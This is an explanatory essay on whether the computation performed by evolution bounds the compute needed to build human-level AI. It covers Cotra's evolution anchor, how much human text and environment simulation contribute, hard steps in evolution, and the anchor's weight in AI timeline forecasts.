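The final training run can shrink even as the search behind it grows. GPT-5's final run took less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, because OpenAI's spending on computation for research was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

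A company's budget also leaves out what it learned from competitors. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. They suggest that companies behind the leaders can copy what works and skip many experiments, which would explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right. If it is, MiniMax's own spending greatly understates the search its models depended on.

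Even a generous estimate of the whole field's computation is small compared with evolution's. Suppose that ten companies each used ten times as much computation as Grok 4's training, for a total of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If the field's computation grew fivefold every year, all the earlier years would add about another quarter. Researchers' brains also did some of the searching. If 100,000 researchers worked for 20 years, and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second day and night, they would add roughly another 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

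The total is a little over 10^29 FLOP, about 12 orders of magnitude below Cotra's. Counting the omitted experiments and the researchers' thinking therefore narrows the gap of 14 orders of magnitude by only two or three.

### What human text contributes

Human text could account for much more of the gap. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an attempt to do without it (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2025). His project at OpenAI tried to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Typing and clicking at random almost never completes a task, so the program received too few rewards to learn from.

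Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early, because the network lacked knowledge it could have gained by first learning to predict text. Developers today train such programs on top of language models, and Fable 5.2's result on OSWorld suggests that this works well. Karpathy's project also used older network designs and much less computation than today's programs, so its failure doesn't prove that human text was necessary.

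Part of the benefit is constant feedback. When a model learns to predict text, the training program checks its guess for each word against the actual word. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, got this feedback on about 15 trillion tokens, or word-sized units. Natural selection provides no feedback this detailed, and Karpathy's program had about as little as the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

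Text also contains the results of people's thinking. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this point in another interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), describing pretraining data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". A model can learn from a physics textbook without repeating the experiments, or the mistakes, that led to it.

The thinking behind the text can also be measured in FLOP. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if each lived for 32 years, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP altogether. Only a tiny part of that thinking was written down, but writers also depended on what earlier generations had taught them. If the computation counted for training includes all those lives, the gap falls from 14 orders of magnitude to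 6, and if it also includes the evolution of the people who lived them, the gap disappears.

A company that already has the text doesn't have to repeat any of this. For such a company, the comparison shows that broad ability can be reached with at least 12 orders of magnitude less computation than a plain replay, even after a generous allowance for experiments. It doesn't show that a search without the text would need anywhere near as little computation.

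Gradients and shorter tests, which improve the search itself, have saved roughly three to five orders of magnitude in small experiments. If they saved no more than that in large models, most of the gap would have to come from human knowledge and the differences between the models and human minds. The savings may well be greater in large models, but nobody has measured them there.

### Evolution, childhood or both

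Training may not correspond to evolution at all. If it corresponds only to the inner search, the right comparison is with one person's upbringing.

| Training compared with | Computation (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| All nervous systems up to modern humans | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times more |
| All human brains so far, for 32 years each | 10^35 | 2 × 10^8 times more |
| One human brain, for 32 years | 10^24 | 500 times less |

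On the last comparison, engineers use 500 times as much computation as nature, so they have made no gain. Cotra's own figure for this comparison, the lifetime anchor, is much higher than the simple product, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than nature's. Epoch AI gives the anchor's median as about 10^28 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used about a twentieth of that.

Karpathy is wary of comparing models with animals, because the two come from very different processes. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Language models, which he calls "ghosts", come from imitating what people have put on the internet. Still, he described pretraining as "crappy evolution", the practical way to give a system some built-in knowledge and intelligence, as evolution did for animals, before reinforcement learning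 begins.

Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply knowledge. The genome can't list every synapse, so it passes on something closer to a method for acquiring knowledge during life. Pretraining, by contrast, directly sets the connection strengths in a finished network.

Karpathy accepted that the analogy was imperfect. He replied that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, develops general procedures for recognising patterns and solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much, and he would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core". If he is right, only the core corresponds to what evolution produced. Nobody knows what share of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into the core, or whether a network could develop it without also learning all the facts.

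A trained model can also learn from examples and corrections within a single conversation, without any change to its parameters. Patel suggested that pretraining produces this ability much as evolution produced the ability to learn during life, which would make training the outer search and the conversation the inner one. Karpathy was less sure that learning in pretraining and learning in conversation differ so sharply. Some research has found that a network learning to fit a straight line from examples may internally take something like gradient steps.

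A conversation is a poor substitute for a childhood, however, because a model's working memory normally lasts only as long as the conversation, whereas a child keeps much of what it learns. Training leaves much less information per token. Patel calculated that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stores only about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text. Its working memory uses 320 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, about 35 million times as much. Since a model permanently retains only what it learns in training, training has to replace part of childhood as well as evolution.

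Sutskever reached a similar view. He thought pretraining is meant to fill the role of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, but differs greatly from each. A 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

People typically read three to four words a second. At that rate, someone who read for every waking hour of 15 years would get through about a billion words, around a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training text. This comparison leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches, which might contain far more data than the words.

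Sutskever thought evolution could explain some of the difference, because it has given people a small amount of extremely useful information. He thought the case was strong for vision, hearing and movement. For example, teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight, and he believed that at five he could already recognise cars as well as driving requires.

Emotions may be another inheritance from evolution. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that evolution may have built in part of what machine learning researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A learner with a good value function can abandon a bad plan without waiting for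 the final result. He wasn't sure whether pretraining could provide the same thing.

Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. Yet people learn them from far fewer examples than models need, and apply what they learn better to new problems. Sutskever took this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He also said neurons might perform more computation than researchers think, which would raise estimates of the total computation done by both the brain and evolution.

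His argument rules out a special instinct for programming, but the general ability to learn is still a product of evolution. If people do have a better way of learning, then evolution produced a method that engineers have not yet found. The gap of 14 orders of magnitude would then be between a completed search and an unfinished one, and finishing the engineers' search could take much more computation, or mainly a new idea.

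### Measuring the gain from search alone

A system that learned without human data would be much better evidence, and one exists for a single board game. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, with no records of human games. Epoch AI lists it as one of the first two models to use more than 10^23 FLOP.

That is at least a 5,000th of Grok 4's training computation, for an ability that covers only one game. Go also suits this method unusually well, because its rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Few problems that people face have these properties. People also designed AlphaGo Zero's network and learning method, so even this result doesn't measure search alone.

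In 2025, Karpathy had seen no convincing equivalent of self-play for language models. He suggested that one model could set increasingly difficult problems for another to solve. This might reproduce some of the competition that drove the evolution of intelligence. But if both models had first learned from human text, it would not isolate the gain from search either.

A cleaner experiment would train two systems of the same design from random starting values in a simulated world, and give one of them human text as well. The difference in the computation they needed to reach the same ability would show how much computation the text saved. To include the outer search, a further version would also have to find its own learning method, as Google DeepMind's search for reinforcement learning rules did on Atari games. The total would have to include the computation used for every failed attempt and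 for simulating the world.

The target could also be an animal's intelligence. Patel quoted Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as believing that anyone who could build the equivalent of a squirrel would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence. A squirrel would be a good target because human writing is of little help in learning to leap between branches. Nearly all of the 600 million years in Cotra's estimate had passed before the first squirrels appeared, so evolution's total computation by then was already close to 10^41 FLOP. Engineers who produced a squirrel's abilities without human data could therefore compare the computation they used almost directly with the evolution anchor.

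How much we could infer from this about human intelligence depends on the size of the last step, from animal to human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected that step to be comparatively small for anyone who had managed the rest. Karpathy was more doubtful. He would have expected evolution to keep producing animals that do animal-like things, and he finds it surprising that one species began to build up culture and knowledge.

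## Is evolution's computation an upper limit on the cost of building intelligence?

One argument for an upper limit doesn't depend on the efficiency gain, which nobody has measured. Evolution produced human intelligence, so repeating evolution should produce it again. Engineers with enough computing power could repeat evolution if they had no better ideas, so building intelligence can't take more computation than evolution did, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 FLOP. A gain of 5 or 25 orders of magnitude would only put the computation required further below that limit.

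In their 2023 review of criticisms of the evolution anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound". This bound rests on the assumption that methods people develop are at least as efficient as natural selection. A naive genetic algorithm might be less efficient, but a designer who found that out could copy nature more closely.

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is a firm upper limit only if it covers everything a rerun of evolution must compute, a rerun of that size is likely to succeed, and somebody knows how to set it up. Critics have challenged each condition, but as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, they seldom separate the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to simulate something like it. The limit applies to the simulation, while Cotra's figure measures part of what evolution used.

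### The environment that nature did not have to compute

Cotra counted only the activity of neurons. That activity depends on what the animal sees, smells and touches, so a program can't simulate it without also simulating the animal's surroundings. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in 2022, and Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to estimate the missing computation.

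| What the estimate covers | Total (FLOP) | Relative to 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 | Negligible |
| The atmosphere, in the detail of current research | 4 × 10^29 | Negligible |
| Information processing that Earth's energy could support | 10^45 | 10,000 times more |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 10^19 times more |

Sempere suggested the benchmarks behind the two small figures. Minecraft needs a computer with a peak speed of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a machine used for global atmospheric simulations has a peak of about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied each speed by 10^16 seconds. They acknowledge that this overstates the computation the simulations need. The atmospheric machine simulates a day in 25 minutes, so simulating the atmosphere for 10^16 seconds would take nearly a hundred times less computation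 than their figure.

But neither figure accounts for the number of animals. All 10^21 of Cotra's worms would have to share one copy of Minecraft, a world built of blocks a metre wide. If each worm had its own copy, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times the evolution anchor.

There are many possibilities between those extremes. The animals in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, and using the same amount again to simulate their surroundings would only double the total, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough. Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre-square plot would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, enough to run four copies of Minecraft. This might be plenty for simulating a crow's surroundings. But the average plot also contains 200 million worms, and dividing the computation among them leaves 10,000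 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings.

The figure of 10^45 comes from Ege Erdil, another forecaster, who started from the energy Earth absorbs as sunlight, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space. Sunlight could therefore power at most about 10^47 erasures a year.

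Erdil then deducted 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP involves many erasures, 4 to 5 because real systems are far less efficient than the law allows, 2 to 3 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and 2 because Earth is a hundred times warmer than space. These deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

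This calculation gives an upper limit on how much information processing can have happened on Earth, but simulating Earth could take more computation than that. A falling stone uses no energy to compute its path, but a computer simulating it does. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point about simulation in general, and conclude that 10^45 probably doesn't include the environment, even though they list it as an estimate for simulating the whole Earth.

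The largest estimate, 10^60 operations, comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose. The post argues that an estimate of evolution's computation should not single out neurons. When a person learns, brain activity improves the brain, but evolution improves DNA, which spreads only if the whole animal survives and breeds. The heart, the gut and the weather therefore count as much as the neurons do, so the post counts atoms. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds.

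These inputs multiply to 10^60. The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably a typing error. They also think one operation per atom per second is much too low, because atoms affect one another. Programs that simulate molecules typically update every atom about 10^15 times per simulated second. At that rate, the total would be at least 10^75.

The atom count is for an exact copy, which a search may not need. A heart affects selection mainly by keeping its owner alive, and a program could represent that with a few numbers for health and stamina. Shulman and Bostrom, who preferred an artificial environment to a copy of nature, note that AI programs already develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games and theorem proving. Cotra also expected a model to need more computation than its environment, because programs that play video games use roughly as much computation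 as the games themselves, and those programs could still grow.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes the limit depend on how much computation a simpler environment would avoid, which nobody knows. The limit was supposed to hold whatever ways a designer found to reduce the computation. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this difficulty. They had planned to extend Sempere's objection and spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might produce intelligence. They gave up partly because their result would have rested on speculation about what might be enough rather than on what evolution did.

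### Earth may have been lucky

Rerunning evolution could also fail to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, the people on that planet would see that it evolved on their own, just as they would if it evolved everywhere. This bias is called an observation selection effect. At that rate, engineers would have to simulate about a million planets to expect one success, which would raise a limit of 10^41 FLOP to 10^47 FLOP.

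Shulman and Bostrom apply two rival rules for reasoning about this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose a universe has 1,000 planets with life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Either intelligence is easy to evolve and appears on all 1,000 planets, or it is hard to evolve and appears on one. Every planet where it evolves has the same number of people.

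Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the existence of humans leaves the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve at 50%. Under either hypothesis, someone picked at random from all the people is certain to live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the easy hypothesis becomes 1,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it implies 1,000 times as many people, and its probability rises to 99.9%.

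Simulating one planet takes 10^41 FLOP. That is enough if intelligence evolves easily, but if it is hard to evolve, the search takes about 1,000 planets, or 10^44 FLOP. Weighted by the probability of each case, the expected amount of computation is 5 × 10^43 FLOP under the Self-Sampling Assumption and 2 × 10^41 FLOP under the Self-Indication Assumption.

The Self-Indication Assumption is therefore almost enough to support the limit by itself, with hardly any evidence from biology, and many people distrust it for that reason. In their most extreme case, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that "hard" means intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000. Someone who accepts the assumption should then bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made it look a trillion trillion times more likely to be hard. They should also be certain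 that infinitely many observers like them exist, provided they initially gave that idea any nonzero probability.

Even this assumption doesn't imply that intelligence evolves on nearly every planet. An advanced civilisation might spread through space and use most of the resources it found to simulate people. Once a few civilisations have claimed those resources, further ones add hardly any observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, in which case a successful replay of evolution would take correspondingly more computation.

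### What octopuses and crows add

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence must come from features of Earth that its observers were not bound to find. People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other branches of the animal kingdom.

Moravec's octopus is one such case. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, as Shulman and Bostrom note. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as the great apes.

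In the example with 1,000 planets, suppose that every planet with people also has clever animals outside the people's ancestry if intelligence is easy, but only one in 100 does if it is hard. Finding octopuses and crows on Earth then raises the chance that intelligence is easy from 50% to 99%. The average computation needed falls from 5 × 10^43 FLOP to about 10^42.

The real evidence is weaker than that, because intelligence could be hard in ways that these animals don't reveal. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might be the hard one. Alternatively, the common ancestor might have happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had.

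Luck in the common ancestor would matter less to engineers than it did to evolution, because engineers can study its living descendants and copy their neurons instead of waiting for neurons to evolve again. But a good copy requires an accurate model of the neuron, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that current models might miss something subtle and essential.

Luck in the last step is harder to rule out. The lack of another living species with human-level intelligence may not mean that the step is very unlikely, because humans have driven many species extinct, including all their closest relatives, and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first species to reach this level usually shuts out the rest, most intelligent observers in the universe will find no other species like themselves on their planet, even if the step is easy.

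### Hard steps

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution depended on a few "hard steps", each unlikely to happen while Earth remained habitable. The average waiting time for a hard step is longer than the planet's habitable period.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared this to picking locks. Someone has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and the public hears only about successes. One lock normally takes ten hours and another a hundred. In the successful attempts, both take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on either one ran out of time. The time left over is about as long as the time spent on each of these locks, so the shorter it is, the more hard locks there probably were.

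Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years in this model and has about 1.1 billion left. With n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes at least this early is:

**(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n**

This gives Hanson's figure of 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and about one in five billion for 100. Mark Xu, who summarized the paper, put the number of steps at around five. This rules out a history in which luck sped up evolution hundreds of times, but it doesn't show how hard each step was. As Xu noted, a step that normally takes a billion years and one that takes a hundred billion would leave the same record.

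Erdil nevertheless tried to estimate how much luck adds to the computation required. He used another of Hanson's models, in which a civilisation that expands visibly through space arises about once per 10^20 planets, after roughly six hard steps. Simulating 10^20 planets would take 10^61 FLOP. But engineers could instead simulate one planet for longer and keep it habitable. Erdil drew on a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman that one long computation is far more useful than many short ones run in parallel.

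The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times more likely, so simulating one planet for about 2,000 times longer raises the chance of success as much as simulating 10^20 planets. The table applies this rule to Hanson's central figure and to both ends of the range he considers plausible.

| Hard steps | Extra running time (orders of magnitude) | Total for one planet (FLOP) |
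|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil concluded that the correction is probably at most about six orders of magnitude, but Ahuja and Schmidt caution that this depends heavily on Hanson's model. The calculation also works only if the steps are about equally hard. If a single step accounts for almost all the improbability, doubling the time only doubles the chance of success, and the correction approaches 20 orders of magnitude. The timing record can't rule this out, because it doesn't show which step was hardest.

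Erdil also gave a reason for making no correction at all. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years, they came too quickly to include one. Shulman and Bostrom drew a slightly weaker conclusion, that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

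However, a short final stage doesn't prove that the wait was short. If the last step needed only a large-brained social animal with hands, such animals may have existed for tens of millions of years before one lineage took the step, and other lineages could have taken it too. The wait would then have begun long before the split from chimpanzees, leaving more time for a hard step to happen.

In 2025, Mills and colleagues challenged the whole model in *Science Advances*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. An innovation can look unique because other lineages that had it died out, or because the first lineage to evolve it kept others from doing so. They also argued that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the steps that led to them, so humans may have appeared late because the right conditions did, not because evolution needed a series of unlikely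 events. According to the space science blog Centauri Dreams, this implies that intelligent life is probably more common than Carter believed, and studying the atmospheres of other planets could help settle the question.

If Mills and colleagues are right, the limit needs little or no correction for luck. A designer could also supply the right conditions from the start and skip the wait for them. But their account is a possible alternative that removes a reason for thinking the steps were improbable, without showing that any of them was likely.

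### Can anyone specify what to search?

Even a planet-sized simulation that doesn't depend on luck needs a rule for what counts as a possible brain. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin argues that nobody knows how to write one down. The set of possible designs, or search space, has to include one that can grow into general intelligence and that a search can find efficiently. Without such a set, 10^41 FLOP is not an upper limit, because there is no well-defined search to run with it.

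Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space than the one containing the AI designs of 2020. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she lists several features of brains that those designs lacked. A brain is a complicated network in which signals run backwards as well as forwards, its state changes from moment to moment by a more complex rule, and its structure changes during life. A replay of evolution would also need simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect each brain to its surroundings.

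A search may miss the design that matters if people limit it to too narrow a space of possible designs. Researchers have long used programs to search for better neural networks, but those searches did not produce the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, partly because the spaces people gave them often contained nothing like it. A wider space may include the right design but take too long to search.

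Lin suggested that trying every design in the space would give an upper limit on the computation needed, but the limit would be enormous. A test that simulates a human brain for 32 years takes about 10^24 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^17 tests. That covers every combination of only 56 yes-or-no choices. Testing every combination of 100 choices would take about 10^54 FLOP. A useful limit therefore requires a space in which partial progress can be detected, as it could in nature, and people can't yet say what gave nature's space that property.

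The set of all genomes, together with the cells that read them, is one search space known to work. A simulation of every molecule would include it automatically, which would remove Lin's objection, but would take 10^60 FLOP or more. The figure of 10^41 is for simulating neurons alone, which requires a programmer to replace the genome with an invented encoding. Raj's model suggests that a poor encoding could cancel out most of the computation a designer saves in other ways.

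A commenter on Lin's review traced the disagreement to different starting beliefs about whether the brain has some "special sauce" that lies outside the space of current algorithms and that an imitation of evolution would probably miss. The commenter said this feels about 50% likely to Lin and 10% to Cotra, and considered even 5% generous given how far AI had already come. Lin agreed with this description and replied that this probability may matter more than any FLOP calculation as long as nobody can estimate it.

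Progress since 2022 favours the lower figures. Lin gave reasons to doubt that the designs of that year would lead to general intelligence, and language models have since become far more capable. But the matter isn't settled, because today's models still fail at things that most people find easy. If current designs are enough, engineers will probably build intelligence with far less than 10^41 FLOP, in which case the limit would be correct but they would never need it.

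### A soft limit

The corrections for the environment and for luck multiply, because the environment must also be simulated for every extra planet or year. If the environment takes as much computation as the neurons and Hanson's six steps are equally hard, the total is about 4 × 10^44 FLOP. If every worm needs its own game world and luck adds six orders of magnitude, the total is 5 × 10^54 FLOP.

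A designer, however, could need less computation than evolution did. If the reduction of three to five orders of magnitude seen in small experiments carried over to a full search, the total of 4 × 10^44 FLOP would fall to between 4 × 10^39 and 4 × 10^41, close to Cotra's starting estimate. The total of 5 × 10^54 would fall to between 5 × 10^49 and 5 × 10^51, still far above that estimate.

So 10^41 FLOP is a soft limit. Building intelligence probably wouldn't take more computation than that, but this is only a sensible guess, and it relies on some of the same unmeasured reductions in computation that the argument was meant to avoid assuming. Cotra disagreed with researchers who would expect intelligence to take substantially more computation than all animal brains have performed, but she thought the possibility deserved substantial weight. No firm limit exists near that figure. Even the molecular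 simulation, at 10^60 FLOP or more, would repeat only the conditions on Earth, and with different accidents it might not produce human-level intelligence.

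## Do the estimates constrain dates for human-level AI?

The estimates give at best a rough latest date for human-level AI, and only if growth in computing continues. Turning an efficiency gain into a date also requires knowing how fast the computation available to a single project is growing. That rate has changed so much since 2012 that it now affects the date about as much as the efficiency gain does.

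### From orders of magnitude to years

At the rate that Shulman and Bostrom cited in 2012, 6.7 years per order of magnitude, the 20 orders of magnitude between a gain of 5 and a gain of 25 correspond to more than a century:

**20 × 6.7 = 134 years**

At the fivefold annual growth in training computation since 2020, an order of magnitude takes 1 ÷ log10(5), or 1.43 years, and the same uncertainty is much smaller:

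**20 × 1.43 = 29 years**

The table shows when one project could have enough compute for the search, assuming a plain replay of evolution takes 10^41 FLOP, as the evolution anchor estimates. It starts from Grok 4's training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

| Efficiency gain (orders of magnitude) | Computation needed (FLOP) | Date at the 2012 rate | Date at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
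| 0 | 10^41 | 2121 | 2045 |
| 5 | 10^36 | 2087 | 2038 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 2054 | 2031 |
| 25 | 10^16 | Already passed | Already passed |

With a gain of 25 orders of magnitude, a single modern AI chip could run the whole search in about ten seconds. With any gain above 14.3 orders of magnitude, the search would take less computation than training Grok 4 did. Computing power would then no longer be the obstacle, and the date would depend on when somebody found the right method, which this calculation can't predict.

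The choice of baseline matters less than it did in 2012. Shulman and Bostrom's replay with simple neurons takes 3.5 orders of magnitude more computation than Cotra's total. This difference delays each date by 23 years at the 2012 growth rate, but by only five years if computation grows fivefold a year.

### Why the growth may not last

The 2012 rate describes improvements in computers, but fivefold growth also reflects companies spending more on each training run, and some of it came from AI developers catching up with the computing power that already existed. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Japan's K computer, the fastest machine in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, could have done that much arithmetic in about four months. Developers had been using only a small part of the computing power available, and growth from catching up ends once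 they are using most of it.

Spending also has a limit. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. If a leading run costs $1 billion, the limit is $300 billion, and computation per run grows fivefold a year, spending reaches the limit in a little over four years. Runs then use about a thousand times as much computation as they do at the start. After that, computation grows only as prices fall, and each further tenfold increase takes 8.3 years.

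In this example, a project could afford the search in 2040 instead of 2031 with a gain of 10, and in 2082 instead of 2038 with a gain of 5. Lowering the gain from 10 to 5 therefore delays the search by 42 years instead of 7. Cotra also expected prices to stop falling after they had dropped by six orders of magnitude. If so, a project in an economy of this size could never afford 10^36 FLOP.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected more generally that if Moore's law continues forever, computers will eventually meet any requirement, even an absurd one such as simulating 500 million years of evolution, so Cotra's model mostly restates that assumption. Scott Alexander, who describes this objection in his 2026 review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, replied that every forecast makes background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. His reply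 works for requirements close to today's training runs, but 10^41 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude larger, so any date for it depends heavily on growth continuing.

### Counting better algorithms only once

Researchers also find ways to get the same result with less computation. Forecasters often multiply this algorithmic progress by hardware growth and call the product effective compute. Alexander cites Epoch AI figures in which actual computation grows 3.6-fold a year, an estimate based partly on companies' plans for the next few years. Better algorithms make each FLOP 3.0 times as useful every year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

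Combining effective compute with an efficiency gain can count the same saving twice. With a gain of 5 orders of magnitude, the search needs 10^36 FLOP. A project could run it in 2042 if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or in 2034 if effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms would contribute 4.3 orders of magnitude over the nine years to 2034. If the efficiency gain already includes everything that designers will learn about searching efficiently, it includes those 4.3 orders, and 2034 is eight years too early. Later algorithmic progress can be added only if the gain describes what today's methods save.

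Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, wrote that by 2100, according to Cotra's model, people would be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history had performed. But if GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, raising spending to $1 trillion adds 5.3 orders of magnitude of computation, and Cotra's limit on how far computing prices can fall allows another six, for a total of 2 × 10^34 FLOP. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, her estimate of the computation performed over the course of evolution.

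Better algorithms would have to make up most or all of the difference. On these assumptions, Cotra's model projects that by 2100 someone could afford a search millions of times more efficient than a plain replay of evolution, but not the replay itself. Subtracting a separate efficiency gain would then count much of the improvement twice.

### How much the anchor matters in Cotra's forecast

Shulman and Bostrom resorted to the argument from problem difficulty, which does not imply a date. Cotra instead assigned a probability to each of several requirements. The table lists the weights and medians that Epoch AI reports.

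| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome anchor | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| All the anchors are far too low | Not specified | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. A short horizon is one second to 17 minutes, a medium one is up to 12 days, and a long one is up to 32 years. The evolution anchor is the highest quantified requirement, at 10,000 times the long-horizon median.

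Cotra combined these requirements with her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms. She estimated a chance of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The evolution anchor had little effect on that median. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the anchor alone gives about a 50% chance by 2100. With a weight of 10%, it supplies about 5 of the 78 percentage points in the overall chance by 2100. If Cotra had left it out and scaled up the other weights, that chance would have been about 81%. Assuming the anchor gives almost no chance before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 would have risen from 47% to 52%, and the median would have moved from 2052 to about 2049.

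Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the anchor deserved less weight because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he proposed cutting its weight to 3%. By the same calculation, that moves the median to about 2050, only two years earlier than Cotra's. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's 2020 report gave too little weight to early dates, and in a December 2023 update he put his own median at 2030 or earlier. His other disagreements with Cotra must therefore explain most of the difference between their forecasts.

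Cotra's overall assumptions mattered much more. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median date for transformative AI was 2040 with aggressive assumptions and 2090 with conservative ones. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 ranged from 45% to 2%, with a best guess of 18%.

### An upper bound instead of a best guess

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra produced her report, so he was not an outside reviewer. He agreed with most of the criticisms of the report that he had heard. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by blind trial and error, and he expected computing power to be only one of several obstacles. Developers might also struggle to find suitable training data, for example. He also thought a breakthrough might make most of the computation unnecessary.

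Karnofsky nevertheless thought the estimates could limit which dates were reasonable. If people could afford even the largest training runs that anyone considered necessary, a lack of computation would no longer explain a long delay, and researchers would have had decades to work on the other obstacles. He gave his own probabilities and the range of views he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Views he could sympathise with |
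|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These are judgements, not results from the model. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that into a 60% to 65% probability of arrival by then, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

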